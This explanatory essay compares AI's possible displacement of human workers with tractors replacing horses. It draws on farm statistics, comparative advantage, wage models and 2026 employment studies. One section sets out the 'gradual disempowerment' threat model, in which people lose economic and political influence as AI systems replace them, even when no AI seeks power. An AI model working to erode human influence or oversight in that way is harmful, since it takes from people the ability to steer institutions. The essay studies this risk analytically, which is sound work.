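A machine can take someone's place without any interest in power. Tractors had no goals or intelligence and never controlled horses, yet they replaced nearly all of America's working horses in about 40 years. People owned both and chose tractors because they did the work more cheaply.

### How the tractor replaced the horse

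The number of horses and mules on American farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918 and had fallen below 3 million by 1960, according to *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001). The number of horses in towns and mines fell sooner, from about 3.45 million in 1910 to 380,000 in 1925.

| Year | Farms with a tractor | Farms with horses or mules | Tractors' share of farm pulling power |
|---|---|---|---|
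| 1920 | 4% | about 93% | 11% |
| 1930 | 14% | 80% | 40% |
| 1940 | 23% | 72% | 65% |
| 1950 | 47% | 54% | 88% |
| 1959–60 | 72% | 31% | 97% |

In 1940, most farms still had horses and fewer than a quarter had a tractor, but tractors already supplied about two thirds of the power. About four fifths of the farms with a tractor also kept horses or mules.

The first petrol tractors weighed 9 to 14 tonnes and were useful mainly for heavy work such as ploughing. According to White's *Economic History of Tractors in the United States*, ploughing took about 60% of the power needed to grow wheat, so many farmers kept one or two more horses than they needed for the rest of the year. A tractor could save money if it cost less than those extra horses. From the mid-1920s, lighter models could also weed between rows of growing crops, and farmers began to replace their other horses too. Tractors also became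 cheaper. In 1922, Ford cut the price of its small tractor from $625 to $395.

A horse needs food whether or not it is working. Each mature farm horse ate the crops from about three acres a year, and in 1915 feeding America's horses and mules took 93 million acres of cropland. By 1960 it took only 5 million. Farmers used the freed cropland to grow food and fibre for people, and most of the 80 million acres of pasture that farm horses had grazed went to cattle.

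Horses also took a lot of looking after. Olmstead and Rhode cite official estimates that by 1944 tractors saved farmers 940 million hours a year in the fields and another 760 million, about 45% of the total saving, in caring for animals. Tractors needed fuel and repairs, but in 1955 buying and running them made up only about 6% of farmers' production and living expenses.

Earlier researchers often found that horses and tractors cost about the same, which makes it seem puzzling that tractors replaced horses. Olmstead and Rhode point out that the spread of tractors itself changed the prices of horses and feed. Farmers used land that had fed horses to grow other crops, which almost surely lowered crop prices, and cheaper feed would have made the remaining horses cheaper to keep. Similar costs at any one time therefore did not mean that farmers would keep using horses.

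Farmers sent some horses to slaughter, but the population could fall by about 5% a year almost entirely because they bred too few foals to replace the horses that died. The number later recovered somewhat. In 1999 the country had about 5.3 million horses, nearly all kept for recreation by people who wanted a horse for its own sake.

Tractors also displaced people. By 1960 they were saving the work of about 1.7 million farm workers, and White estimates that the country would have been almost 10% poorer in 1955 without tractors. The workers could learn other jobs, and many who left farming found work in factories and services. A horse's main job was pulling things, so most horses had no other work to do once engines pulled more cheaply.

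### Leontief's comparison with workers

The economist Wassily Leontief doubted that people would always find other jobs. In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), he predicted that the role of humans in production would shrink just as the role of horses had. Earlier machines had replaced muscles, but computers were starting to replace mental work, first simple tasks and then more complex ones.

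Workers can be displaced even as their measured productivity rises. *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (Leontief, 1979) uses horses to show this. Productivity usually means output divided by the number of workers. If a farm's harvest stays at 100 tonnes while the number of horses falls from 20 to 5, the harvest per horse rises from 5 tonnes to 20. The horses seem four times as productive because tractors now do most of the work that horses used to do.

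Accepting lower pay might not help people either. In another article from 1983, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016), Leontief pointed out that a farmer couldn't put off buying a tractor by feeding the horses less. There may always have been some price at which a horse was worth using, but that price no longer covered the horse's food.

Leontief also wrote that "human beings are not horses", because they can reason and vote. He wanted shorter working hours and other income to make up for lost wages. His example was a family farm in Iowa that had bought modern machinery. The family earned little more from their work than they had 50 years before, but they lived much better because they owned the machines.

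Conversable Economist replies that the example leaves out the neighbours. Most farming families had to find other work, because the share of Americans who worked in farming fell from at least 25% to 2% or 3% over those 50 years. It also notes that unemployment has not risen steadily since Leontief wrote, although incomes have become more unequal. His warning was at least premature, but the machines of his time could do only a small part of what people do, so the decades since are weak evidence about machines that can do nearly all of it.

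### Why a worse worker can still have a job

Economists often answer the comparison with horses with the idea of comparative advantage. A worker has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less other work to do it than someone else would, even if the other person does it better.

Suppose that a machine is much better than a person at both engineering drawings and medical appointments.

| | Drawings per hour | Appointments per hour | Drawings given up for each appointment |
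|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Person | ½ | 1 | ½ |

If the machine's owner wants a medical appointment, the machine has to make two fewer drawings to provide it. If the person provides it instead in exchange for one drawing, the owner saves a drawing, and the person gets twice as many drawings for an hour's work as they could have made alone. Both gain, even though the machine is 20 times as fast at drawings and five times as fast at appointments.

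The trade makes sense only because the machine's time is scarce. If the owner had a second, idle machine, it could hold the appointments instead.

The economist Noah Smith thinks this scarcity could last. His Noahpinion post *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* argues that AI needs computing power and people don't, so the owners of computing power will always use it first for whatever is most valuable. More AI would also make society richer, and a richer society would find more uses for AI. Smith therefore thinks people might keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at everything, though he says this isn't certain. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* also predicts that demand for computing will grow faster than its unit cost falls.

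Computing is still scarce by this standard. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents based on frontier models at once. Working around the clock, these agents would work as many hours as roughly 140 million to 720 million people with a 40-hour week, which is far fewer people than the world's workforce. But the same chips could run billions of agents based on efficient open models, which may be good enough for many jobs.

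### How wages could fall below what a person needs

Comparative advantage guarantees that people can gain from trade, but not that they can live on what they earn. Suppose that each drawing in the example sells for $200, so an hour of the machine's time is worth $2,000. It would pay to use the machine for appointments only if each one sold for more than $400, so a person could charge up to $400 an hour.

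Now suppose companies build more machines until an hour of machine time sells for $10, which just covers its cost. A drawing then costs $1 and an appointment $2, and nobody will pay a person more than $2 an hour. The person still has a comparative advantage in appointments, and an hour's pay still buys two drawings. But eight hours of work brings in only $16, which isn't enough to live on if food and rent cost $40 a day.

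The things machines make have become much cheaper, so the person is worse off only because food and rent haven't. Food and housing depend on land and energy, which machines also use. If machines didn't compete with people for anything, people could keep trading with one another much as they do now.

Smith accepts this. He thinks horses lost out because they competed with other things for city land and for people's time and effort. He says food mattered less because it was getting cheaper. On farms, food seems to have mattered more than he allows, since feeding horses used more than a fifth of the harvested cropland. For people, he worries most about energy. If owners of AI could turn ever more energy into computing, they might bid up the price of energy until people couldn't afford fuel or food. He expects governments to prevent this with taxes or limits on data centres.

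Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, is more pessimistic. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means machines that can replace people in every kind of work, including physical work. Barnett starts from a standard formula for how much an economy produces:

*Y* = *A* × *L*ᵃ × *K*ᵇ × *W*ᶜ

*L* is labour, *K* is capital such as factories and roads, *W* is land, and *A* is the level of technology. The exponents add up to 1. In a competitive market, the wage is the extra output from one more unit of labour, which is proportional to *A* × *L*ᵃ⁻¹ × *K*ᵇ if land is fixed. Machines that can replace workers count as labour, so copying them raises *L*.

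Suppose the exponents are 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land. If labour grows tenfold and nothing else changes, the wage falls by 60%. If capital also grows tenfold, the wage falls by only 21%. Even if both grew a millionfold, the wage would still be a quarter of its original level, and a fourfold rise in productivity would be enough to restore it.

In this example, better technology could keep wages up for a long time. Barnett agrees that wages may rise at first, but argues that technology can't improve forever. If productivity grew by 1% a year, it would be about 10¹²⁹ times higher after 30,000 years, and that number is far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, the shortage of land will push wages down. The formula may also understate the problem, since it assumes that capital and labour can always make up for a lack of land.

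Before the Industrial Revolution, wages couldn't stay below subsistence for long, because people starved and the survivors could then earn more. With machines, wages could stay below subsistence, because machines would be worth running as long as their work covered their upkeep, which could be much less than a person needs. Barnett guesses that wages have about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100.

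Restrepo (2025) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about pay in *We Won't be Missed*. Companies would automate all the work that growth depends on but might leave some less important work to people. Wages would approach the value of the computing needed to replace a worker, the same limit as in the example. Fortune (2026) quotes Restrepo's view that average wages would be higher than today "if compute and human skill are the only scarce resources", although labour's share of the economy would shrink. Barnett's argument depends on land and energy being scarce as well, which seems likely in the long run, so Restrepo's result is better evidence about the years before machines start to crowd people out.

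### Living on something other than wages

People could also live well without wages. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect wages to collapse but most people to become much better off, because they also get income from investments and other sources. Their company, Mechanize, works on automating jobs, so it has an interest in this view.

There could easily be enough money to support people. Suppose the economy grows tenfold while labour's share of income falls from 60% to 5%. If total income is 100 today, wages are 60. Total income would rise to 1,000, of which workers would receive 50 and the owners of machines, land and other assets 950. A tax of a little over 6% on the owners' income would be enough to pay people as much as all wages do now.

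Horses had no such income, because they couldn't own tractors or tax the farmers who bought them. But many people own hardly any investments either, and would depend on others to agree to the tax.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, doubt that people would keep enough influence to get it. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because they need people to function. As AI replaces people, both kinds of influence would weaken, even if every AI did what its owner asked and none sought power.

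Automated companies would outcompete the rest, as Hendrycks and Patel also expect. As wages fell, people would have less to spend, so companies would have less reason to make what people want.

Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. Kulveit and colleagues note that states funded by oil revenue tend to be less responsive to their citizens because they need less from them. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might be in a similar position. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse orders, so a government has to avoid turning them against it. Machines that did their work would remove this limit on its power.

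Culture has also depended on people. An ideology that ruins its followers usually dies out with them, but one that AI systems produced and passed to one another could survive however much it harmed people.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on a healthy part of society to correct the others would only move the problem. If wages collapsed and the government shared out the profits from AI, for example, the state would provide most of people's income but no longer get much of its own from them, which would give it power over them that it doesn't have now. Companies can also influence the governments that regulate them, as tobacco companies did for decades by using their money to shape both laws and public opinion.

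They distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich but lose their say in what happens. This is closer to dominance, though it doesn't require a single ruler. In absolute disempowerment, which is displacement, people struggle to get food, land or energy in an economy that no longer needs them.

The main objection is that people start with far more power than horses ever had. They own nearly everything, make the laws, and can anticipate the danger. Existing institutions can also outlast some of the conditions that produced them. Retired people do little paid work, but they vote in large numbers and governments treat them well. Norway has been rich in oil for decades and is still a democracy, probably because it was one before it found the oil.

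These examples weaken the argument about taxes more than the one about soldiers. Norway's police officers and soldiers are still people, and retired people have the support of their working children and of voters who expect to grow old. No state has yet been able to do without its people altogether, so there is no direct evidence about how one would behave.

The argument also assumes that AI will keep improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they combine uninterrupted technological progress with the gradual loss of human influence. Progress might be interrupted if customers lost their incomes or voters turned against AI companies. But even then, competition between countries would give governments a reason to keep paying for better AI. In Lo and Zhao's model, a shrinking human population can give less support to AI, which reduces the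 benefit of helping people and may speed up their decline.

### What has happened to jobs so far

Studies from 2026 give mixed evidence on whether AI has begun to displace workers. The Stanford paper "No Widespread Displacement..." (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the United States in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In France, companies have cut permanent hiring of young people more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, but the Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) found no clear fall in the total number of workers. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

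The Canadian result suggests that some of the weakness in youth hiring has causes other than AI. All three studies concern AI that still fails at more than half of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Forecasts for the next few years are also fairly mild. In the most extreme case in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, the economy is 32% larger in 2030 and wages for mental work are 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI, while other wages grow faster.

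Several years of rising wages would not settle whether AI will displace people in the long run. Kulveit and colleagues present a simple model in which wages rise as automation spreads, then collapse shortly before machines can do everything. Similarly, the number of horses on American farms was still growing when the first petrol tractors went on sale in 1902.

### Why high running costs may not protect people

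The human brain is extremely efficient, but an employer has to pay for more than a brain. Wages also have to cover a worker's food, home, children and time off, just as a farmer had to feed a horse all winter. People may therefore lose much of their work to machines, even expensive ones.

Suppose a machine needs 20 kilowatts, a thousand times as much power as a brain, to do a job as fast as a person. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of what a data centre costs, 20 kilowatts of computing costs about $19 an hour if the whole centre lasts five years and runs all the time. Someone who costs an employer $30 an hour could therefore lose the job to the machine, even if it were no better at the work and used far more energy than their brain. Idle time and mistakes would raise the machine's cost.

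The cost objection is therefore much weaker against displacement than against superintelligence, because a machine of moderate ability only has to do a worker's job more cheaply than the worker does. Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, a machine that costs $390 an hour today would cost the same as the $30 worker within a year.
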